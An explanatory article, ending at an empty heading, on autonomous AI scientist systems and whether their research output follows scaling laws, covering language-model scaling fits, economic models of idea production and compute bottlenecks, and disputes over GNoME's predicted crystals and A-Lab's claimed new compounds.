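# Autonomous AI scientists and whether research output follows scaling laws

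## What AI scientist systems do and what a scaling law would claim

An AI scientist is a computer system that takes a research aim and carries out a study largely by itself. It forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment or analysis, and writes up the result. Current systems run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model works as an agent, meaning it acts in steps and uses tools such as code, literature search or laboratory equipment. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its tools, memory and working procedure.

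Since 2025 several groups have claimed that the output of these systems grows predictably with computing power, length of run, number of agents or model quality. The claim is patterned on the scaling laws of language models, which are fitted formulas that developers use to estimate a model's error before paying for a large training run. With a similar formula for research, a laboratory could estimate how much more it would discover with ten times the budget. But while researchers measure a language model's error in much the same way everywhere, they have not agreed on how to measure findings.

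### What counts as an AI scientist

In its broadest usage, which FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* criticises, "AI scientist" means any system that automates some part of science with AI, even a chatbot with a literature search tool. FutureHouse is a San Francisco laboratory that builds such systems, and its co-founder Andrew White has proposed a much stricter definition. Under it, a system must take a general direction of discovery and produce experimental results, an analysis, and a paper on a novel discovery that "could pass peer review in a specific domain". FutureHouse judged that no system, including its own, had fully met this standard.

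White's definition would also settle what to count, since a system given one direction either produces one publishable discovery or doesn't. Under looser definitions, the output can be a list of drug candidates, a benchmark score or a sentence in a report, and there is no reason to expect these to follow the same growth curve.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, also grades systems by autonomy, from L0, where people do all the research, to L4, where the routine steps need no person. It places the integrated systems of its time at L2, where the AI does much of the work and people verify it. To reach L3, a system must produce credible results without a person routinely checking each step, so chaining more steps together is not enough. Most AI scientist systems therefore rely on human checking as well as computing power, and a curve that plots research output against computing power alone leaves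 out the checking.

An AI scientist system works in a loop. It reads the literature, forms a hypothesis and a plan, runs the experiment or analysis, puts the result through validation or review, and writes it up. One pass through the loop is called a cycle, or iteration. According to *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), these systems differ from older AI tools for isolated tasks because evidence from one cycle informs decisions in the next.

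In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied FutureHouse's system of the same name to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that a laboratory could test. A language model ranked them, and phagocytosis was selected, the process by which support cells behind the retina engulf and clear debris. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might strengthen this process, and ranked those too. People tested the top five in the laboratory and uploaded the raw measurements, and Robin's data-analysis agent identified one compound, Y-27632, as effective. Robin recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second round of drugs. Of the ten drugs the team tested in that round, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, performed best.

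The agent found a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis over control cells, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both favour the drug, but if Robin were scored by effect size, the agent's analysis would give it a score about four times as high as the human one. *Nature* published the work in May 2026 (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*). Any treatment would still have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to the publisher's news site, Nature Asia.

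Robin needed people for its laboratory work, but other systems run entirely on computers. One is The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a later one, in which coding agents draft the task, generate ideas, run the experiments in an isolated environment, build baselines for comparison and write the report. A controlling program manages several of these agents in parallel and checks each stage against a rubric. Kosmos, which like Robin comes from FutureHouse, analyses data that people supply, as does OpenScientist. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist and reports domain experts' assessments of it on five biomedical cases. A few systems control robot laboratories. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*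 (Wik, 2026) describes one for yeast biology at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

For scaling, the important difference between these systems is how hard it is to check their results. Whatever decides that a result is correct is called a verifier, and it can be a proof checker, a test, an experiment or a human judge. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search with biomedicine. In the first two, a computer can verify a candidate solution with negligible effort, and researchers have tightened the known bounds on decades-old open problems by having programs generate and grade candidates in bulk. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Ten times the computing power can therefore yield roughly ten times as many checked candidates in mathematics, but in biology the extra hypotheses go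 untested unless laboratory capacity grows too.

### Scaling laws for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 0.14. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called its parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, a quantity called compute.

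Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two did not limit performance. A power law has the form y = a·x^k, so multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x, and the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. For compute, the exponent k was about −0.05, and the relation held across eight orders of magnitude.

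It cannot hold for ever, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. Many later fits therefore include a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−k)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty what a writer will put next. A sets the scale of the removable part, and k determines how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a scaling law this way and warns that the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, so the law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

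If k = 0.05 and there is no floor, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply but are dependable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published fits, and nearly all of those without a floor have an exponent close to 0.05.

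Two years after Kaplan's work, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a version that separates model size from data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to argue that the field was allocating its compute badly. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. By that standard Gopher, a model from their own company, DeepMind, was far too large for the compute used to train it, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. It gives about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters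 and 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take about the same compute to train. The difference is nearly a fifth of the amount by which Gopher's loss exceeds the formula's floor of 1.69. DeepMind trained the smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation. The company fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at partial results, it forecast the final loss with high accuracy.

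Scaling laws earned their reputation under favourable conditions. The input ranged over many orders of magnitude, researchers agreed on how to measure the output, and larger training runs matched their forecasts. Prediction gets harder when the output is closer to what people want from a model. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, after leaving out the 15 hardest problems and grouping the rest by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a different task, where smaller models had done worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Scientific findings are much further removed from next-token loss than programming exercises are.

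### Three inputs that might scale

The claim that research scales with compute may refer to any of several quantities. One is training compute. A developer uses more compute to train the model, then puts it in the same harness and gives it the same problems. The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann relate training compute to loss, but they don't relate loss to research output.

Another is test-time compute, the computation used to run a finished model. The model stays fixed, and more computation goes into each problem. The extra computation can extend a single line of work, with each attempt building on the last (sequential search), or run several independent lines and keep the best (parallel search). In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the term search scaling for the case in which the extra computation runs experiments whose results steer the next experiment. Search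 scaling differs from simply generating more answers because the benefit depends on whether the agent learns from what it observes. More experiments also bring more chances to misread a result, and more chances for a candidate to look good by luck. Deng and colleagues therefore score their systems on held-out data, which the agent could not see while it worked. They also distinguish the nominal budget, such as ten iterations, from the resources a run actually used, because one system may do far more work in an iteration than another.

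The last input, the number of agents or of experiments running in parallel, is hard to convert into compute because the number of model calls depends on how the agents are organised. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a single agent working for k steps makes on the order of k calls, a team of n independent agents makes n·k, and a team that debates over d rounds makes d·n·k. With ten steps, three agents and three rounds of debate, that is 10, 30 and 90 calls, so three agents can use either three or nine times the compute of one. Adding agents does not always improve results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which deals with teams of agents that write software, cites several studies in which the gains levelled off or turned negative as the team grew. The proposed explanations are redundant outputs, too little diversity among the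 agents and growing coordination overhead.

In practice, all of these tend to change together. A group that moves to a newer model, lets it run longer and adds agents within the same year will probably see its output rise, but it won't be able to tell which change was responsible.

### Four conditions for a scaling law of research

A scaling law for research would need a defined input, an output measure that means the same thing at every scale, data across a range wide enough to determine the curve's shape, and correct predictions outside that range.

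A scaling law needs a clearly defined input because some errors in measuring it change the exponent. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model sizes behind Hoffmann's Chinchilla fit were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent. They refitted the law under three readings of the sizes, and the results barely changed. Deliberately multiplying every size by the same factor also left the exponent essentially unchanged. But when they added or subtracted the same amount from every size, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the amount. A fixed amount has the largest proportional effect on the smallest runs, so it bends the curve. AI scientists also have inputs of this kind. For instance, Robin's data-analysis agent relied heavily on experts to write its prompts. If that labour is about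 the same for short and long runs, and nobody counts it, the exponent will be wrong.

A scaling law needs a measure of output that keeps the same meaning as the input grows. A loss of 2 means the same thing for a small model and a large one. This is much less clear for a count of findings, since a longer run may use up the easy results first, split one result into several, or produce claims faster than anybody can check them. Suppose a system reports 10 findings from a small run and 100 from a run ten times as large. The exponent appears to be 1, with no diminishing returns. But if 80 per cent of the small run's findings are correct and only 20 per cent of the large run's are, the number of correct findings rises from 8 to 20, and the exponent is 0.4. Someone therefore has to check the findings to know how the scientific output scales.

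A study that covers a single order of magnitude can show that research output rises without showing what kind of curve it follows. For example, the power law y = x^0.3 and the logarithmic curve y = 1 + log₁₀ x never differ by more than about 6 per cent between x = 1 and x = 10, which is less than the scatter one would expect in most measurements of research. At x = 1,000, the power law gives 7.9 and the logarithm gives 4. A study also needs enough measurements. A curve with a plateau has at least three free constants, so it can usually be made to pass exactly through three points, which leaves no data to test it with. Even the language-model laws are sensitive to the choice of range. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in their data, so projections from their smallest models disagreed with projections from larger ones. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling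 Laws* (2025) notes that the form of a fitted law depends on the range of compute and the training runs selected.

Prediction is the hardest condition to meet by accident. A flexible formula will fit almost any smooth set of points, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict the next one. OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before training had finished, so it could not adjust them to the result. Such tests are expensive, and even the best-known laws have had few of them. Hoffmann and colleagues list as a limitation that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. The equivalent test for an AI scientist would be to forecast, before a run ten times longer than any so far, how many of its findings the same judges will accept.

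## The 2025 proposal that science will follow scaling laws

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* that scientific discovery might follow its own scaling laws, with the number and capability of autonomous research systems as inputs. The proposal covers all of science but does not include a formula relating these inputs to discovery. Economists have a formula that can relate them, and since 2025 several economists have applied it to AI research.

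### The autonomous generalist scientist

Zhang and colleagues envisage an autonomous generalist scientist, a system that combines AI agents with robots so that it can work in any discipline, both on a computer and in a laboratory. Four of its five modules handle literature review, hypothesis generation, experiments and manuscript preparation. The fifth handles outside feedback and the system's reflection on its own work. Zhang and colleagues also grade research systems by autonomy, from level 0, where people do the work, to level 5, where machines do it.

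Zhang and colleagues begin their argument with the limits of human research. Experiments done by hand are slow and expensive, many problems need more disciplines than one person can master, and the number of researchers is limited. A working machine can be copied. Machines can also record every step, including the failed attempts that seldom reach a journal, and other machines can start from those records. Zhang and colleagues expect a "flywheel effect", in which the systems use accumulated knowledge to make more discoveries, which add to that knowledge. Robots could also work in environments too extreme for people.

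These are good reasons to expect more research from more machines, but a scaling law must quantify the increase. Zhang and colleagues plot World Bank figures for publications and researchers and project both into the future. They give no equation, fit no exponent and report no experiment. Publications and researchers have risen together, but the plot can't isolate the effect of adding researchers because funding, computers and the pressure to publish have changed too. A trend among human researchers also may not apply to copies of a machine.

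The capability levels from 0 to 5 only rank systems. A system at level 4 isn't twice as capable as one at level 2, so the level can't serve as the input of a power law.

A month later, *A Vision for Auto Research with LLM Agents* (2025) made much the same conjecture, that "similar power-law behaviors may emerge" if agents can take on literature review, hypothesis generation and experiment design at scale. This too was a suggestion for future work.

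### A formula for the production of ideas

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was trying to repair a failed prediction. Many models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a faster rate, and the record of the industrialised countries showed no such effect. His remedy was a more flexible formula for the output of research, now usually written as:

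dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas found so far, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ones are found, for example per year. S is the number of researchers, and θ sets their overall productivity. The exponents λ and φ determine how the rate scales.

λ describes what happens when many researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Suppose that a laboratory has a thousand times as many agents, all equally able. With λ = 0.75, the flow of ideas rises by a factor of 1,000^0.75, or about 178. With λ = 0.5, it rises by a factor of about 32. The average agent then produces 18 per cent of what it produced before in the first case, and 3 per cent in the second.

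λ could be lower or higher for machines than for people. Copies of one model are likely to hit on the same ideas because they have had the same training. Too little diversity was one of the explanations given for why some teams of software-writing agents stopped improving as they grew. But if every agent can consult a full record of what the others have tried, as Zhang and colleagues expect, fewer will repeat an experiment.

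φ describes the effect of past ideas on new ones. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, offers an image for each sign. When φ is positive, researchers stand on the shoulders of their predecessors, and earlier discoveries make them more productive. When φ is negative, research is like fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

The flywheel amounts to a claim that φ is positive. With a fixed number of researchers, that is enough for the flow of ideas to increase, but not for knowledge to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives a growth rate of θ·S^λ·A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises if φ is below 1. If φ is 0.5, for instance, each doubling of the stock of knowledge raises the flow of ideas by 41 per cent and lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent.

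φ also affects what a scaling experiment would find. Just after a laboratory adds agents, the stock of ideas has hardly changed, so the flow rises in proportion to S^λ. Later, the extra ideas begin to help or hinder. If the number of agents then stays constant and φ is below 1, the stock eventually follows

A ∝ (S^λ·t)^(1/(1−φ))

where t is time. The exponent on the number of agents is now λ/(1−φ). With λ = 0.75, three values of φ give very different results:

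| φ | Growth of the stock over time | Exponent on the number of agents | Stock with 1,000 times the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | t^0.67 | 0.5 | about 32 times as large |
| 0 | t | 0.75 | about 178 times as large |
| 0.5 | t² | 1.5 | about 32,000 times as large |

The flow would initially jump by a factor of 178 in all three cases. A short experiment can therefore measure λ, but a test of the flywheel has to last long enough for agents to build on each other's findings.

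### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the productivity of human research across a range of industries, products and firms. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an outcome divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated from research spending and researchers' pay. They found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density on computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

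This fall does not rule out the flywheel, because research productivity in this sense falls whenever φ is below 1, even if φ is positive. A density that doubles every two years rises about a millionfold in four decades. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), an 18-fold fall in productivity during a millionfold rise in density implies that φ is about 0.8. Earlier advances in chips helped later ones a great deal, but not enough for the same number of people to keep up the same percentage growth.

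Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions the choice of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If one idea is a doubling of transistor density, each researcher now produces less than an eighteenth as many ideas as in the early 1970s. But if one idea is a fixed number of extra transistors per square millimetre, the yearly output of ideas has risen about a millionfold while the number of researchers has risen 18-fold, so each researcher produces more than 50,000 times as many. Anyone who fits a scaling law to AI scientists also has to choose how to count ideas, and the exponent will depend on that choice.

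Duplication also complicates the result, because dividing by the number of researchers assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.75, 18 times as many researchers would produce only 8.7 times as many ideas, even if ideas had become no harder to find, so duplication alone would cut research productivity by about half.

A record of steady growth isn't enough to estimate λ and φ separately, but it gives the ratio λ/(1−φ), the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. For Moore's law the ratio is nearly 5, since transistor density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times.

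Most estimates of the ratio for software are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published figures of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The ranges around these figures are wide, from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

In AI research, a ratio of 1 is an important threshold because more efficient software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, they can run more than twice as many, and progress accelerates with no new chips or people. This is called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case that this could happen. Such an explosion would be the strongest form of Zhang and colleagues' flywheel, and the case for it assumes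 that artificial researchers can make progress without more computers to experiment on.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the number of researchers in Jones's formula with a combination of labour and research compute, the computing power a laboratory spends on experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps research output, however much there is of the other.

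Better researchers may choose their experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what others learn only from large ones. But they still have to test their ideas, and in AI the decisive tests can take a great deal of compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

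Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow with the largest models. Each unit of compute gets cheaper, but an experiment at the scale of the newest model gets more expensive because the models grow faster than the price of compute falls. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

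The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The figures for research compute are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

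If labour and compute have equal weight and compute stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in agents raises effective research effort about 330-fold when σ = 2.58 and not at all when σ is zero. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an intermediate case, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. There, a thousand times the labour raises output roughly tenfold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than about 32-fold. If λ = 0.75 applies to this tenfold increase, the flow of ideas rises about sixfold, compared with 178-fold when compute is no constraint.

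Even without a hard ceiling, fixed compute weakens the feedback. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill set σ to 1, which means that a given percentage increase in an input always has the same percentage effect, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight. On their figures for the growth of AI software, compute and staff, the ratio of output doublings to input doublings is just under 1. If only labour grows, only its one-third weight counts, and the ratio drops to about 0.3, well short of what self-sustaining acceleration would need.

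In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave out labour and treat experimental compute as the only input to research on algorithms. They measure output by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In their main model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they added human labour as a second input, the reduction was about 45 per cent, so their forecast depends little on leaving labour out. It depends much more on the assumption that experimental and training compute grow at similar rates.

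All these estimates draw on past growth, when compute, staff and software improved together. An experiment could separate their effects. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute they give research teams. This would be expensive with people, so they propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute. Researchers studying AI scientists would want to measure the effect of AI labour anyway.

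### More agents or better ones

Zhang and colleagues name both the number and the capability of machine scientists as inputs. Jones's formula includes only the number, S, so a more capable agent has to count as several ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a project has parts that no agent can do, adding more agents won't complete them.

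Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The remaining tasks need people, who become the bottleneck because one task can only partly substitute for another. Capability therefore limits how far research capacity can rise, and the number of agents determines how close it gets to that limit. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity at most about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90 per cent of them.

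Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point with a simpler calculation. If two necessary processes each use half the compute, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. The same would apply to time in Zhang and colleagues' five modules. If experiments take up half of a study's length, making reading, hypothesising and writing instant would at most double the pace. This is the best argument for including robots in the proposal, but robots are much harder to copy than software because each one has to be built, supplied and maintained.

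Tadepalli estimated the returns on both margins, using the growth of time horizons for capability and falling costs at a fixed level of performance for efficiency. An intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1. The central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely constraint. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli cautions that this share isn't a probability, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, the limit on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree.

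Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect of capability on research more directly. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and so avoids the problem with levels. In their calibration, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about seven points to the index. They assume that tripling efficiency again requires three times as much research effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if those seven points triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

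To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI in engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

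Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure very likely an overestimate, and a gain on engineering tasks raises total research effort by less, because labour is only one of the inputs. The figure also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the index points are for different models. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, and an average over more than a year would hide a recent rise. If they are right, the relation between capability and research isn't a power law with a fixed exponent, and a curve fitted to the early models would underestimate the gains from later ones.

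## Materials discovery by prediction and by robot laboratory

Materials science had a scaling claim before Zhang and colleagues proposed one for all of science. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals, and reported that its predictions improved as a power law with the amount of training data. On the same day, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days. Critics soon disputed both results, mainly over what counts as a new material.

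### Predicting which crystals are stable

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Chemists judge this with the convex hull, the lower boundary of a plot of energy against composition for all known compounds of the same elements. A crystal on the hull is stable, and one above it tends to decompose. Its height above the hull, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, shows how unstable it is. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, can supply the energies, but it is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal.

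Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained neural networks to choose which crystals to evaluate with density functional theory (DFT). Their system, GNoME, generates candidates by replacing some or all of an element in a known crystal with a similar element, and it produced more than a billion over the whole project. A network represents each candidate as a graph of atoms linked to their neighbours and predicts its energy. GNoME then uses DFT to evaluate the candidates predicted to be stable or nearly stable. The DFT results are added to the training data, and the stable crystals are added to the known crystals used to generate the next candidates. Merchant and colleagues repeated this loop six times.

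The first network, trained on about 69,000 materials, had an average error of 21 meV per atom, and the final one had 11. The hit rate, the share of predicted stable crystals that DFT confirmed, rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. A second version worked from chemical formulas alone, and its hit rate rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent.

The power law relates prediction error to training data, so discoveries need not follow one too. The error roughly halved while the hit rate rose more than 13-fold. This is partly because many candidates lie close to the hull, where a small error can put a crystal on the wrong side. Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for such models, reports that even accurate models can produce unexpectedly many false positives there. The hit rate also can't exceed 100 per cent, so once 80 per cent of the calculations succeed, even a perfect network could find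 at most a quarter more stable crystals per calculation. More data may not explain the whole rise, because each round also changed the stock of crystals from which candidates came.

The number of discoveries depends on the baseline. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases, but only 381,000 of them, about one in six, lay on the hull once Merchant and colleagues had updated it to include the new crystals. Later searches may displace some of these as well. Even the lower figure far exceeds the output of other groups, whose work raised the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023.

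### How many of the crystals are new materials

DeepMind announced the result in a post by Merchant and Cubuk (2023), *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) objected to the word "materials", which their field usually reserves for useful compounds. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They read the first 250 entries in a public selection of the crystals, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. For each of the ten they found a known compound with a closely related structure.

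Cheetham and Seshadri's most general objection is that the calculations leave out disorder. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. The calculation gives each element its own sites in the crystal because it describes matter at absolute zero. At the temperatures of a real synthesis, the two would almost certainly mix at random over the same sites. The product would then be a variant of a known structure, and the predicted crystal would not form. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11 per cent of the list.

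Ten random entries are a small sample. If a quarter of the entries on the list had no known relative, a draw of ten would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time. But an estimate for the whole list supports the sample's result. Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist, and colleagues trained a model on experimentally determined structures to predict disorder. As Nature reported in 2025, the model predicted that 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's stable crystals would be disordered in reality.

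Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead authors, accepted that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered, and said the tool was mainly meant to point to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds, and that GNoME had helped guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds.

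Chemists made the 700 compounds without GNoME's help, so the compounds are better evidence of its accuracy than of its discoveries. Merchant and colleagues counted 736, 184 of them new since the project began. They found 4,180 usable experimental entries with the same composition as a GNoME crystal, so about 18 per cent of these also matched in structure. They consider this a lower bound because their matching was strict.

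A more direct test is to try to make the predicted compounds. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, did this with 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Three previously unreported compounds formed in a predicted structure. A fourth sample had a composition already in the literature but a new structure, different from the predicted one. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into mixtures of other phases.

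Success rates vary widely with the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. The successful group kept to a single family of compounds that chemists understand well. In the 34-compound test, forecasting disorder from the chemical formula alone would have helped filter the targets. The forecast probability of disorder was 20 per cent or less for all six targets that formed a predicted structure, and above 50 per cent for nine of the ten that came out disordered.

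*Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a much lower figure, that chemists have made only 2 per cent of more than 50,000 phases predicted by DFT surveys. But that isn't a success rate, because it counts compounds nobody has tried to make the same as those that failed.

### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

A-Lab automates attempts to make target compounds. For each target, models trained on published syntheses generate up to five recipes and a heating temperature. Robots mix the powdered ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other models use this measurement to determine the product's crystal structure. If less than half of the product is the target, an algorithm uses the reactions observed so far to generate another recipe.

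*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of that analysis, about two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the targets, and chemists had already reported most of the rest.

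Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led A-Lab, told Nature that the laboratory had made what it claimed, and that researchers typically count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. Szymanski and colleagues replied formally with an *Author Correction* that conceded part of the criticism. They removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data. They analysed the other 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper now has "inorganic" in its title instead of "novel".

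The number of compounds credited to the same 17 days of work is therefore 41, 36 or zero, depending on who counts and which rule they use. The correction supports the claim that A-Lab can work out how to make a compound without having seen its recipe, but it doesn't restore the claim of discovery. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material actually made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

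The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, also shows what limited A-Lab. It tried 353 recipes, and 30 per cent of them produced their target. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the system made the other six by learning from its failures. Among these near-stable targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between calculated stability and success, which suggests that more accurate predictions of the kind GNoME makes would not have helped much. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 failed targets. Two more targets formed when people reground the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures.

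### Measuring a self-driving laboratory

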